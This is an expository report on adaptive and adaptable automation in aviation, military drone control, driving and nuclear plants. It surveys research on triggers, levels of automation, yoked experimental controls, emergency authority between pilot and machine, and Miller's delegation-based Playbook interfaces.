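# Adaptive and Adaptable Automation: Who Should Decide When a Machine Takes Over More of the Work

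## What is shifted, when, and by whom

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person did before or could otherwise do. In most automated systems, a designer fixes the division of work in advance. In others, it changes during use. The machine may take over a task for a few minutes, hand it back, or begin to act where before it only gave advice. The automation is adaptive if the system makes the change without a request, and adaptable if the operator makes it. Both terms come from human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, and much of the research behind them concerns pilots and the operators of unmanned vehicles.

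A soldier supervising four reconnaissance drones might have little to do for a quarter of an hour but watch them fly their routes. Then two cameras pick up vehicles at the same moment, a third drone runs into bad weather, and headquarters asks a question over the radio. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, expected this kind of work in the US Army's planned Future Combat Systems. They predicted that control of unmanned vehicles would pass from a few trained specialists to many soldiers, some of them on the move and under fire, and that their workload would change quickly and unpredictably.

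Software can do some or all of the work of identifying vehicles for this soldier. It can mark the spots in an image that are worth checking, propose a label and wait for approval, apply the label and leave time for a correction, or label everything on its own. Each of these is a level of automation, a measure of how much of a task the machine does. Sheridan and Verplank published an early scale of such levels in 1978. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a later ten-level scale that McDaniel drew up for fighter aircraft. At the sixth level, the machine displays its next action and needs the pilot's consent to take it. At the ninth, the pilot can watch a series of actions but cannot alter it.

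A single level of automation seldom describes a whole system. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo separate four functions that a machine can support: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level. Their example is THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which has fairly high automation in the first three functions and little in the fourth, so that a human controls the execution.

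Task load is the amount of work that reaches the soldier, such as the number of targets per minute, which an experimenter can set and count. Mental workload is the demand this work places on a person relative to their capacity at the time. The same task load can therefore produce different workloads. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that a superior pilot may have capacity to spare where an average pilot is already at the limit. People also manage their own workload by planning ahead and postponing what can wait, which makes workload even harder to infer from task load.

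Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The soldier has it if he knows that the third drone is burning extra fuel in the wind, that it can no longer complete its route, and that a gap in coverage will open in a few minutes. Automation can reduce workload and weaken situation awareness at the same time. If software labels every vehicle, the soldier has less to do, but he may also know less about what is on the ground when a label is wrong. This is why it is attractive to raise the level of automation when the soldier is busy and lower it afterwards.

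### Four arrangements and a confusion of names

| Arrangement | Who changes the level during use | In the drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody; the designer has fixed it | The software always proposes a label and waits for consent |
| Adaptable | Only the operator | The soldier turns on automatic labelling when images pile up, and turns it off later |
| Adaptive | The system, without a request | The software starts labelling alone when images pile up, and stops later |
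| Hybrid | Either one, under stated rules about who prevails | The software may start labelling alone, but the soldier can cancel this or start it himself |

Researchers do not use "adaptive" and "adaptable" consistently. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, follow a taxonomy that Scerbo published in 2001. The user initiates changes in an adaptable system, while either the user or the system can initiate them in a truly adaptive one. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, note that some authors separate the two terms. They follow what they consider the more common practice of calling all of it adaptive and treating the operator's command as one trigger among others. A general finding that "adaptive automation" helps can therefore rest partly on experiments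 in which the operator initiated the changes.

From here on, "adaptive" has the narrow sense given in the table. Most of what Scerbo calls adaptive is hybrid by the table's definitions. A system that proposes a change of level and waits for the operator to approve it is also hybrid, because the system initiates the change and the operator decides whether it happens.

The aircraft autopilot has been classified in different ways. *What to Automate* (2013) uses it as an example of adaptable automation, because the pilot can adjust its level at any time. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, classes it as static, because its level stays the same unless the pilot intervenes. The two papers disagree about whether switching a fixed mode on and off changes the level of automation. In this report it does, because invocation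 covers both turning automation on or off and changing its level. An ordinary autopilot under the pilot's control is therefore adaptable.

### The loop and its triggers

An adaptive system works in a loop. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) bases its diagram of this loop on a cycle of perceiving, selecting and acting. Sensors and data feeds supply information about the operator, the machine, the task and the surroundings. A component called the adaptations manager uses this information to select a change, which the automation and the display carry out. The change alters the situation, the sensors register the result, and the cycle starts again. For the soldier, this might mean that the software detects a backlog of images, takes over the routine ones, and returns them once the backlog has cleared.

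Handing work back to the operator needs as much design as the machine's takeover. According to Feigh and colleagues, earlier research focused on when to start a change and gave less guidance on how long it should last and when it should end, even though autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly had already contributed to accidents. Where the threshold is set also matters. O'Hara and Higgins warn that if an operator's performance crosses it every few seconds, the automation will switch every few seconds too.

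An adaptable system goes through the same steps, except that the operator does the sensing and deciding. The soldier has to notice the backlog, judge that automatic labelling would help, and turn it on, just when he has the least attention to spare. But he may know something that no sensor registers, such as the fact that the vehicles in the picture belong to a friendly convoy.

The condition that causes an adaptive system to change the level is its trigger. The usual list has five families. Later authors credit all five to Parasuraman and colleagues, who in fact set out four methods in 1992 and mentioned combinations as a way of getting the best of each:

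- Critical events: the level changes when a specified event occurs. When an aircraft begins a certain kind of attack run, for example, the system automates all its defensive measures.
- Operator performance: slow or wrong responses count as a sign that the operator needs help. The 1992 report has the wider heading of workload measurement, with performance as one possible measure.
- Physiology: signals such as brain activity, heart rate or pupil size stand in for the operator's mental state.
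- Models of the operator: a program predicts from a theory of human performance when the operator will need help.
- Combinations of these, such as an event that counts only if a measurement also indicates high workload.

Shifting automation in response to set events is simple and fits military doctrine well, but it doesn't account for how the pilot is coping. Measurements of the pilot can capture this, but only as well as the measure allows. A model's accuracy depends on its underlying theory, and a complex task may need many models.

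Feigh and colleagues give another list of five, sorting triggers by the source of the information: the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, and time and place. Their operator category includes direct requests. In this report, a direct request is an invocation by the operator rather than a trigger, because triggers are only the conditions on which a system acts unasked.

Someone other than the operator may also decide when automation takes over. Parasuraman and colleagues describe an example in Aegis, a combat system on US Navy ships. The ship's commander chose a small set of rules, known as doctrine, for the current situation. In one mode, the system prepared a missile when an enemy aircraft reached a specified range, and the operator pressed the fire button. In another, meant for attacks that left too little time to react, the ship's defences operated without the operator.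 The arrangement is adaptive because the system changed the level of automation during use without a request from the operator, but the commander had chosen the rules before the fight began.

### What can change besides who does the work

So far the drone software has changed only who labels the images. Much of the literature also considers only changes in who does a task. Feigh and colleagues distinguish four kinds of change, which they sum up as who, when, how and what.

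The "who" is the allocation of functions, as when a collision-avoidance system takes over the flying because another aircraft is so close that human reflexes may be too slow. The "when" is the scheduling of tasks, including their duration and priority. For example, alerting systems in airliners hold back minor warnings during takeoff and landing. The "how" is the form of the interaction, such as whether information arrives as text or sound. The "what" is the content, as when a car's map shows more detail in a city and a wider area on a motorway.

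One system can do several of these together. The Communications Scheduler, an experimental aid for soldiers, detects high workload and then takes over the soldier's job of sorting incoming messages. It also changes the order in which they appear and stops displaying them automatically, so the soldier fetches them when he has time. An experiment with such a system tests all the changes at once, so researchers cannot tell from a good result which changes produced it.

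Handing over a task does not settle who is responsible for its outcome or who has authority over how it proceeds, so Feigh and colleagues treat these as separate from the assignment of the task. If the software labels the vehicles but the soldier still answers for mistakes, he now has to check the labels instead of producing them. Authority can also shift while the software does the same labelling, for example if it used to wait for the soldier to approve each label and now proceeds unless he objects. This would be a change of level on a scale like McDaniel's, but Feigh and colleagues classify it as a change in the interaction. "Raising the level" is therefore a loose description unless one also specifies the task and what happens to the operator's veto.

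### From Rouse to the Navy and NASA

For much of the period after the Second World War, designers divided work between people and machines once, guided by lists like the one Paul Fitts published in 1951 of what each does better. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a history by people who took part in it, traces the idea of a changing allocation to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. William Rouse proposed it for human–machine systems in 1976, and a year later he described a scheme that would reassign tasks according to the operator's moment-to-moment workload. Rouse recalled that when he and his colleagues presented the concept to pilots in 1974–75, the comments ranged from cautions to "outright ridicule". By 1987 he found pilots positive, if still conservative.

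The physiological branch is about as old. In the 1970s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on a "biocybernetic" channel between pilot and aircraft. In 1985 Hancock, Chignell and Loewenthal proposed linking physiological signals to a program that would reallocate tasks. Hancock had come to the problem from the physiology of stress and how the nervous system regulates the body.

Parasuraman and colleagues conceded in 1992 that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the benefits of adaptive automation in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit, and that their design advice rested largely on "armchair" analysis. The US Navy set out to supply the evidence through its Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits programme. The programme began around 1989, since *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) reports on its third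 and fourth years. Parasuraman's part of the 2013 history dates its funding to 1980, which must be a mistake.

Morrison defined adaptive automation as person and machine sharing control over when automation starts, when it stops and what form it takes. This definition is closer to the table's hybrid row than to its adaptive row. The programme studied, among other things, how often automation should switch on and off, how workload and situation awareness change, and whether the operator or the computer should control the changes. Its summary chart paired each kind of trigger with each way of altering a task and marked the combination as helpful, harmful, mixed or lacking data.

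NASA came to adaptive automation through its interest in the pilot's state of mind. *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) describes the agency's research into how such states arise and which psychophysiological factors contribute. In 1995, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome presented a system that computed an index of the operator's engagement from brain waves and used it to reassign a task. Later experiments on brain-driven automation, including those of Bailey and colleagues, built on this system.

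Practice has moved more slowly than research. In 2012 Feigh and colleagues judged that most adaptive systems were still experimental, mainly because it was hard to build machines that could assess the user's state and needs. Vogl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that current aircraft often rely on automated processes that the pilot selects manually.

### Why experiments need a yoked control

Suppose a group of operators using adaptive automation performs better than a group doing everything manually. The system may have helped at the right moments. But the adaptive group also had less total work, because a machine did part of it, and more variety, because they switched between two ways of working. Either of these differences could explain the result, even if the switches were timed no better than chance.

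A yoked control rules out these explanations. Each participant in the control group has a partner in the adaptive group and receives the partner's schedule of changes. If automation came on for the partner after 40 seconds and went off after 70, it does the same for the yoked participant. Both have the same amount of automation and the same number of switches, but only the adaptive partner's state affects when the changes happen.

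Bailey and colleagues used the yoked design twice. In their first experiment, 40 undergraduates did a set of flight-like tasks at once, including a tracking task that alternated between manual and automatic. Half of them controlled the alternation through their own brain signals, and the other half received the first group's schedules. In the second experiment, half of the participants could press a button that automated the tracking for ten seconds, and each had a yoked partner with no control over the automation.

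Replaying a participant's own session to them might give a closer match than using another person's, but practice could affect the results. Parasuraman and colleagues discuss a related design by Fuld, Liu and Wickens, in which people watched a recording of their own earlier manual session, believing it was a computer's work, and looked for wrong decisions. They detected errors better than they had in the manual condition, but practice may account for the gain because they had already met the difficult cases. Using a different person as the yoked partner avoids this problem but introduces differences between individuals.

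The comparison also has limits. If both partners meet the same rush of targets at the same time, a schedule that suits one will partly suit the other. A small difference between them then means that fitting the changes to the individual added little, though the timing may still have helped both. With adaptable automation, the yoked participant loses the choice, is spared the effort of making it, and has to put up with unannounced changes. A difference between the two groups combines all these effects, and separating them takes additional conditions or measurements.

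## The case for letting the system decide

Researchers argued for system-initiated changes well before they had yoked experiments to test them. They reasoned that the demands on an operator vary, so any fixed division of work will sometimes be wrong, and that operators have the least attention to spare for requesting help when they need it most. The researchers concluded that because a system can detect this need, it should act without waiting for a request.

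Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control*, illustrates the first step with an airliner. Pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation during take-off. In the climb they may leave vertical navigation to automation, in cruise they often hand over both, and in the descent they may take one back. A designer who had to fix the division for the whole flight could automate neither, one or both, but none of these designs would be practical. People also tire, so they may do a task better than a machine at the start of a shift but not later on. The airliner example supports only the first step, because the pilots make the changes themselves, which makes this adaptable automation.

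William Rouse supplied the second step in 1988, reasoning that an operator with enough attention left to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. Prinzel (2003) quotes Rouse's requirements for such aids in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*. Help should increase when performance would otherwise become unacceptable, the aid should become simpler to deal with as demands rise, and the aid will "quite likely" have to initiate the changes. Rouse was right to hedge, because he had in mind an aid that needs instructions and supervision, and pressing a single button may take far less attention. Researchers later tried to measure the difference in experiments.

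For the third step, Hancock and Chignell proposed in 1988 that a system compare the operator's effort with the difficulty of the task. The designer chooses a criterion, which can be mental workload, performance or both, and the system moves parts of the task between person and machine to improve that criterion. Parasuraman and colleagues added requirements in 1992. According to Inagaki's summary, the measurement has to show which component of the workload is too high or too low, and the algorithm has to suit the individual, since operators differ in capacity.

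Scerbo and his co-authors pointed out that performance measures come late, when the operator may already have needed help for some time. Glenn Wilson notes, in the history by Hancock and colleagues, that in a highly automated cockpit there may be hardly any performance to measure. He wants continuous monitoring of the operator's state, because help at the wrong moment interferes with the work and makes it more demanding.

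The researchers did not all agree. Prinzel reports that Parasuraman and colleagues wanted automation to come on only when demands exceed the pilot's capabilities, leaving the pilot in manual control otherwise. Scerbo's version was a hybrid.

### Rouse's two servers

Rouse had first approached the problem through queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976) treats the pilot and the computer as two servers facing the same stream of tasks. The simulated cockpit had a map, flight instruments and a row of dials for subsystems such as fuel and hydraulics. When a needle pointed downward, the subsystem had failed, and the pilot had to type in its number and work through a checklist while also flying the aircraft. In the model, the two servers are very different, make mistakes and communicate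 imperfectly, so the rules for sharing tasks must also keep them from working against each other.

The second server matters most when the first is nearly saturated, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that failures occur at random and that the pilot takes ten seconds on average to deal with one, sometimes much less and sometimes much more (an exponential distribution). If the pilot works alone and failures keep him busy for a fraction ρ of his time, each one waits on average 10 × ρ/(1 − ρ) seconds before he starts on it. If an equally fast computer takes failures from the same queue, the average wait falls to 10 × ρ²/(4 − ρ²) seconds.

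| Failures per minute | Pilot's load without the computer (ρ) | Average wait, pilot alone | Average wait, pilot and computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50% | 10 s | 0.7 s |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40 s | 1.9 s |
| 5.4 | 90% | 90 s | 2.5 s |
| 5.7 | 95% | 190 s | 2.9 s |

The computer saves about nine seconds per failure at half load and about three minutes at 95% load. The last two rows differ by only one extra failure every 200 seconds, yet the wait when the pilot works alone more than doubles. Rouse and colleagues cite a similar result by Nazarov, who studied a queue with two service channels. Assigning arrivals according to the state of the queue cut costs by up to 30% compared with a fixed rule, but the gain was insignificant unless the load was close to capacity.

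The argument so far does not justify switching the computer on and off, which makes sense only if running it has drawbacks, such as its errors or the pilot's loss of situation awareness. If it were as fast as the pilot and had no drawbacks, the best policy would be to leave it on. The queueing models that Rouse's group reviewed penalize running a server, each switch, and keeping customers waiting. In several of them, the best policy is to start the server when the queue grows beyond one length and stop it when the queue has shrunk to a shorter one. Using two thresholds in this way, known as hysteresis, keeps the server from switching with every small change in the queue.

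### Acting without an order

Delay is a serious problem in Rouse's model, and in some emergencies there is no time for a request at all. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, argues that a machine should then be allowed to act without one. His example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had extended the speed brakes to descend faster and then strayed into the mountains. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilot immediately pulled up and applied full thrust, but he did not retract the speed brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki maintains that a mechanism that retracted them automatically could have prevented the crash. Hardly any situation calls for full thrust and speed brakes together, so the machine would have been completing what the pilot was trying to do.

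One system for combat aircraft gives a "pull up" warning when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, it does nothing more, but if he does not respond, it takes control and flies the recovery itself. Inagaki considers such actions acceptable if the operator has approved them in advance. He also added level 6.5 to Sheridan's ten-level scale, between the level where the machine allows a limited time for a veto and the one where it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 6.5, the machine announces the action as it takes it, so that the operator is not surprised by what follows. Inagaki uses the term "situation-adaptive autonomy" for the general principle that final authority can pass between person and machine as the situation changes.

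Waiting for consent also has drawbacks in slower emergencies. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of the procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant, varying the assumed reliability of the operators and the automation. Expected completion time was shortest when the automation proceeded unless the operator vetoed the action within a set time. Workload was lowest when the automation acted and then informed the operator, so requiring approval first was not the best option on either measure.

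### An engine failure on the runway

Inagaki worked out the argument most fully for an engine failure during the take-off run. The pilot must either stop on the runway or continue, climb away and make an emergency landing. He should stop if the aircraft is below V1, the take-off decision speed, and continue if it has reached V1. This speed varies with factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of runway already used. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to pull back the throttles. A blown tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

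A pilot deciding whether to abort a take-off can make two errors. If he continues when he should have stopped, he has to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. If he stops when he should have continued, he has aborted the take-off for nothing at low speed, but above V1 he may run off the end of the runway.

*Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) uses a model to compare the expected loss from these errors after an alert, which may be false. The pilot may believe the alert, disbelieve it or hesitate. A trustful pilot who hesitates then assumes that the engine has failed, while a distrustful one assumes that it is working. The paper compares both kinds of pilot with an automated system at four points in the run.

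| When the alert sounds | Who can begin to stop by V1 | Who should have authority |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot or machine | The pilot |
| Shortly before V1 | The machine, or a pilot who does not hesitate | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Only the machine | Depends on the situation |
| Later still | Neither | The machine, if the pilot might hesitate |

Early in the run the pilot does better even though he may be slow or mistaken, presumably because he can recognise some false alerts and still has time to stop for a real one. At the last point it is too late to stop safely, so continuing is right whether or not the engine has failed, but a pilot who hesitates and then trusts the alert may try to stop anyway. The third row is surprising because the machine does not always have the lower expected loss, even though only the machine can stop in time. Being faster is therefore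 not enough to justify giving it the authority.

Part of the pilot's difficulty comes from the display. When it shows "engine failure", the pilot should stop if the failure comes before V1 and continue if it comes after, and has to work out which under pressure. In Inagaki's model, an explicit "Go" or "Abort" message makes the expected losses equal at the last point, so the pilot can keep authority throughout. Inagaki, Takae and Moray then tested these messages in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. The messages helped people decide correctly, but some overruns still occurred when they had full authority. None occurred when the computer could take over and continue the take-off. Inagaki's account omits the numbers of participants and overruns, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

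The take-off is also an unusually favourable case for letting the machine decide, because the event is well defined, the aircraft's speed is known, and there is an agreed rule for what to do. None of this is true when a soldier's workload rises gradually.

### Who answers for the outcome

Many designers object that the operator is responsible for safety and must therefore have final authority. Charles Billings and David Woods made this a principle of human-centred automation, and the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. A second, practical objection, which Inagaki accepts, is that computers fail, so the operator has the extra task of watching for wrong changes in the level of automation.

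Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, reply that authority is of little use without time to use it. If an emergency left too little time for anyone to decide and act, it may be unwise to blame the operator merely because he formally had full authority.

They support the reply by comparing two driver aids. When the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does nothing, one aid sounds a warning and the other applies the brakes. The warning prevents an accident only if the system detects the danger, detects that the driver is not braking, and gets him to respond in time. Its chance of success is the product of these three probabilities. Automatic braking depends only on the first two. If the probabilities were, say, 95%, 99% and 80%, the warning would prevent about 75% of the accidents and automatic braking about 94%.

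The calculation covers only real emergencies. On a safe road, a false detection is equally likely to trigger either aid, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning mostly annoys the driver and erodes trust. Because safe moments vastly outnumber emergencies, even a low rate of false detections could outweigh the advantage of automatic action. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this problem but don't calculate the overall balance. Their result shows that automatic action prevents more accidents when it is needed, but not that a car should have it.

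People may also refuse the arrangement. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, considered it necessary for safety but did not assume that people would accept it. In later driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, in which the computer made no errors, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a dangerous lane change, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want to do.

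### Handing work back to a bored operator

Rouse originally aimed to keep the operator's workload near an optimum, and workload can be too low as well as too high. When it is too low, an adaptive system can return a task to the operator to keep him involved, an idea that researchers later tested in experiments. Inagaki imagines a car with lane-keeping support whose sensors show that the driver has barely steered for a while. The system could return the steering to him, but how it does so matters a great deal.

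If the car tells the driver that he seems bored, he may disagree or not hear it. If it offers to let him steer and he does not answer, nothing changes. It could announce that it will hand over in a few seconds unless he objects, but then a driver who is slow to object gets the steering whether he wants it or not. If it hands over first and tells him afterwards, he may not be ready. The worst option is to hand over silently, because he will expect the car to correct itself as it drifts towards the edge of the lane.

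The second step of the original argument does not apply to a bored driver, who has plenty of attention to spare. The case for system initiative now rests on his failure to notice that his attention has lapsed. The system must also diagnose his state more accurately than before, because inactive steering may mean that he is complacent or that he is drowsy, and returning the steering to a drowsy driver could cause the accident it was supposed to prevent.

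### What has to be true

The case for adaptive automation holds only if operators often fail to call for help they need, and the system detects that need more reliably than they do and early enough to be useful. The system's unrequested changes must also do more good than harm, and adaptive automation must work better than a well-chosen fixed level of automation.

How demanding this is depends heavily on how often the operator needs help. Suppose that the soldier with the four drones needs it in 5 minutes out of every 100. He turns on automatic labelling in 3 of them, whereas the system would detect the need in 4.5 on average, giving him 1.5 more minutes of useful help. If the system also takes over in a tenth of the other 95 minutes, he gets 9.5 minutes of help that he did not need, more than six for each useful minute gained. This may be worthwhile if the unneeded help does no harm, but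 not if he loses track of what is on the ground each time the system takes over.

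## The case for letting the operator decide

If the soldier turns on automatic labelling himself, he knows that it is on and why. Supporters of adaptable automation argue that a change the operator chooses himself will not escape his notice or surprise him, and that he knows goals and circumstances the system cannot sense. *What to Automate* and *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* both cite Oppermann's 1994 work for the concept. In 2007 Christopher Miller, a designer of interfaces for unmanned vehicles, developed it in detail with Raja Parasuraman, who had helped make the case for adaptive automation fifteen years earlier. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, they claim that adaptable automation can improve situation awareness, balance mental workload and raise overall performance.

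### What the operator knows

O'Hara and Higgins give the example of a nuclear plant operator who is working through a procedure and knows that maintenance staff are about to return a piece of equipment to service. The automation has no information about this, so the operator may prefer to take the steps himself. He may also lower the level of automation to keep up his manual skills, or raise it because he is about to turn to another job. A system that monitored his current workload and performance could not infer any of these reasons from them.

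*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* says that people must be able to override lethal systems in combat because the commander's goals may change, the target may be friendly, or something may happen that the automation cannot handle. These are reasons to let the operator overrule the machine, which a hybrid system also allows, but they do not show that only the operator should start a change.

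The argument from awareness bears more directly on who should start a change in automation. O'Hara and Higgins cite research by Mosier and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that operators monitor changes in an automated system's mode poorly and are often unaware of them. Billings and Woods warned in 1994 that users may be unable to predict what an adaptive system will do. Operators who start the change themselves at least know that it has happened, although they may forget the setting half an hour later. They may also be more willing to use the automation, since people who value their manual skill may not want a computer to decide when they can use it.

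### Workload against unpredictability

Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off among the operator's workload, the automation's unpredictability to the operator, and competence, meaning what person and machine can accomplish together.

Suppose the soldier and his software have to label a certain number of vehicles per minute. If he labels them all himself, he knows every label but has a lot to do. If he hands over the labelling, he has less to do but can no longer predict what label a vehicle will get. If he also lets the software decide when to take over, he no longer has to watch for a backlog, but he cannot be sure who will label the next image. For a given level of competence, handing decisions to the software therefore lowers his workload but increases unpredictability, and taking them back does the reverse. Better technology or a better interface can ease this trade-off, for example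 by letting him request help with one word instead of ten keystrokes.

Adaptable automation adds some workload but keeps the timing of changes predictable. How much the extra workload matters depends partly on how long the help is useful. Suppose that ten images arrive per minute and that automatic labelling saves the soldier two seconds on each, or 20 seconds per minute. If he needs 15 seconds to notice the backlog, decide, and turn the software on, he makes up that time after the software has run for 45 seconds. Those 15 seconds hardly matter in a ten-minute rush, but in a 30-second burst he would do better without the software.

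Some automation needs much more instruction. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, noted in 1988 that many automated aids add work when the operator is already busy. For instance, if air traffic control changes the runway in the last minutes of a descent, the crew has to reprogram the flight management system, the computer that holds the route. O'Hara and Higgins add that operators sometimes manage their workload by not asking for help. Adaptable automation therefore needs a way to ask for help that takes little effort but still lets operators say what they want.

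### Delegating to a machine

People who supervise other people have the same problem, and they solve it by delegating. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* uses delegation between people as a model for controlling unmanned vehicles. The supervisor remains responsible for the outcome, decides how detailed the instructions are, and has to know what the subordinate can do. The supervisor and subordinate also need a common language for talking about tasks. Miller's language for vehicles is a shared task model, a hierarchy in which each task divides into smaller ones, down to actions a vehicle can reliably carry out by itself.

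*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) uses travel arrangements to explain levels of automation. An assistant told only "Get me to LAX on Monday" has more autonomy than one told which booking site to use and to book a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. The assistant also has more autonomy if he can buy the tickets without approval, or spend $5,000 rather than $100 before he has to ask. Miller therefore defines a level of automation by how abstract the delegated task is, what resources come with it, and how much authority the subordinate has over both.

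His scale of authority has seven levels. At the lowest level, the machine has no authority. At successively higher levels, it may criticise the operator's plan, recommend its own, carry out a plan once the operator has approved it, proceed unless the operator intervenes, act and inform the operator, or act without informing the operator. The level can vary within one job. On a flight to photograph a target, the operator might want to approve how the aircraft takes off, leave the route entirely to the software, and accept only recommendations about the photograph.

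Miller distinguishes five ways of instructing the automation, which an operator can combine:

| What the operator gives | Example | What the automation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Destroy this airfield | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| A plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Something to avoid | Do not fly through this valley | Avoid it if possible, or report that it cannot |
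| Something to include | Use this rendezvous point | Include it if possible, or report that it cannot |
| A policy | Some messages have priority when bandwidth is short | Choose actions that best serve the stated priorities |

A policy lets a commander make decisions in advance, when there is time to think. But if the system later changes its own level of automation under that policy, nobody has asked for that particular change, so the system is no longer purely adaptable.

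### How Playbook plans a mission

Miller and his colleagues built several delegation interfaces under the name Playbook. The name comes from the book of rehearsed moves that a sports team uses. A coach can call a complicated move by name because the players already know its outline, and they decide the details within it. One prototype, developed with Honeywell Laboratories, plans missions for teams of unmanned combat aircraft. To plan an attack on an enemy airfield, the operator goes through these steps:

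1. He chooses a play. The opening screen offers three types of mission: interdiction, airfield denial, and suppression of enemy air defences. He selects airfield denial. The task model already specifies that this mission consists of flying in, attacking and flying out, and that it may include an attack on air defences before or during the main one.
2. He supplies four required items: the target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. He can mark them on a map.
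3. He adds as much detail as he wants. He can select the aircraft, have them fly in together or dispersed, restrict their altitude on take-off, or set points along the route. He can also skip this step.
4. He presses "Finish Plan", and a planning program fills in the rest. If he has not said how to fly in, the program works out a take-off and one or more legs of flight. If he has not selected aircraft, it does that too.
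5. The program checks whether the plan is feasible. If the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel, it reports that it cannot find a workable plan. Otherwise it passes the plan to the software that controls the aircraft, which can make small adjustments during the flight.

In extreme cases, the operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with five selections, presumably the play and its four required items. This weakens Rouse's argument that someone with enough attention to instruct an aid could probably do the task himself, since making five selections takes far less work than planning every flight. But the operator made these selections on the ground before the mission. Miller was still adapting Playbook for use in flight, where the software would have to recognise, for example, that an aircraft already in the air does not need to take off. The prototype therefore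 provides little evidence about whether a soldier under fire would have time to call a play.

Calling a broad play also leaves some unpredictability. The operator knows the aircraft will attack the airfield, but not which route they will take. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, accepts this because automation usually can't save people mental work if they have to follow everything it does. He proposes that the terms of the delegation should guide what the automation reports. For example, an operator who has set an altitude limit would want to hear if the aircraft could not keep to it, but might not need to hear about each turn on a route he left open.

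### Experiments with robots and drones

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the interface, they could call automated plays, direct the robots manually by setting waypoints, or do both.

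When operators could not predict whether their opponents would take an offensive or defensive posture, the delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened missions. In another experiment, participants performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they rated their workload slightly higher. This is consistent with Miller and Parasuraman's trade-off, in which the operator does some extra work to get a more competent and predictable system.

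A further experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and whether a play could go to one robot or several. With four robots, participants did better with the flexible interfaces, but with eight this advantage disappeared. Supporters of adaptive automation would expect this, because an operator with too much to supervise has little attention left for choosing among options, though there may be other explanations. Two years later, *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, which Parasuraman co-wrote, still described the evidence for delegation as preliminary and called for tests under high workload and stress.

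Shaw and colleagues (2010) varied the number of automation levels available. According to O'Hara and Higgins, students controlled three drones, using unarmed ones to identify hostile targets and an armed one to attack them.

| Condition | Levels available to the student |
|---|---|
| Manual | Manual control only |
| Two options | Manual control, or scripts that carried out a task such as targeting |
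| Three options | The same two, or fully autonomous operation in which the student still approved each weapon launch |

Students tracked targets more successfully as the number of options increased, and they did best with three. The experiment also included an unexpected event that the automation could not handle. Students took manual control of whatever the event had affected and automated more of the rest. This is a sensible use of adaptable automation, but the time they took to deal with the event did not differ significantly between the conditions.

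O'Hara and Higgins object that the experiment compares the two adaptable conditions only with manual control, so the improvement may have come from having automation at all rather than from being able to change its level. Adding the third option does not solve the problem, because it gave the students both another choice and a higher level of automation than the other conditions allowed. A fairer test would include groups with scripts or autonomous operation fixed throughout.

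The RoboFlag results partly address this objection, because participants also did better with flexible interfaces than with restricted ones that still offered automation. But the flexible interfaces gave them more tools as well as more freedom to choose among them. Neither set of results shows that the operator, rather than the system, should make the changes. Kidwell and colleagues compared those two arrangements in 2012.

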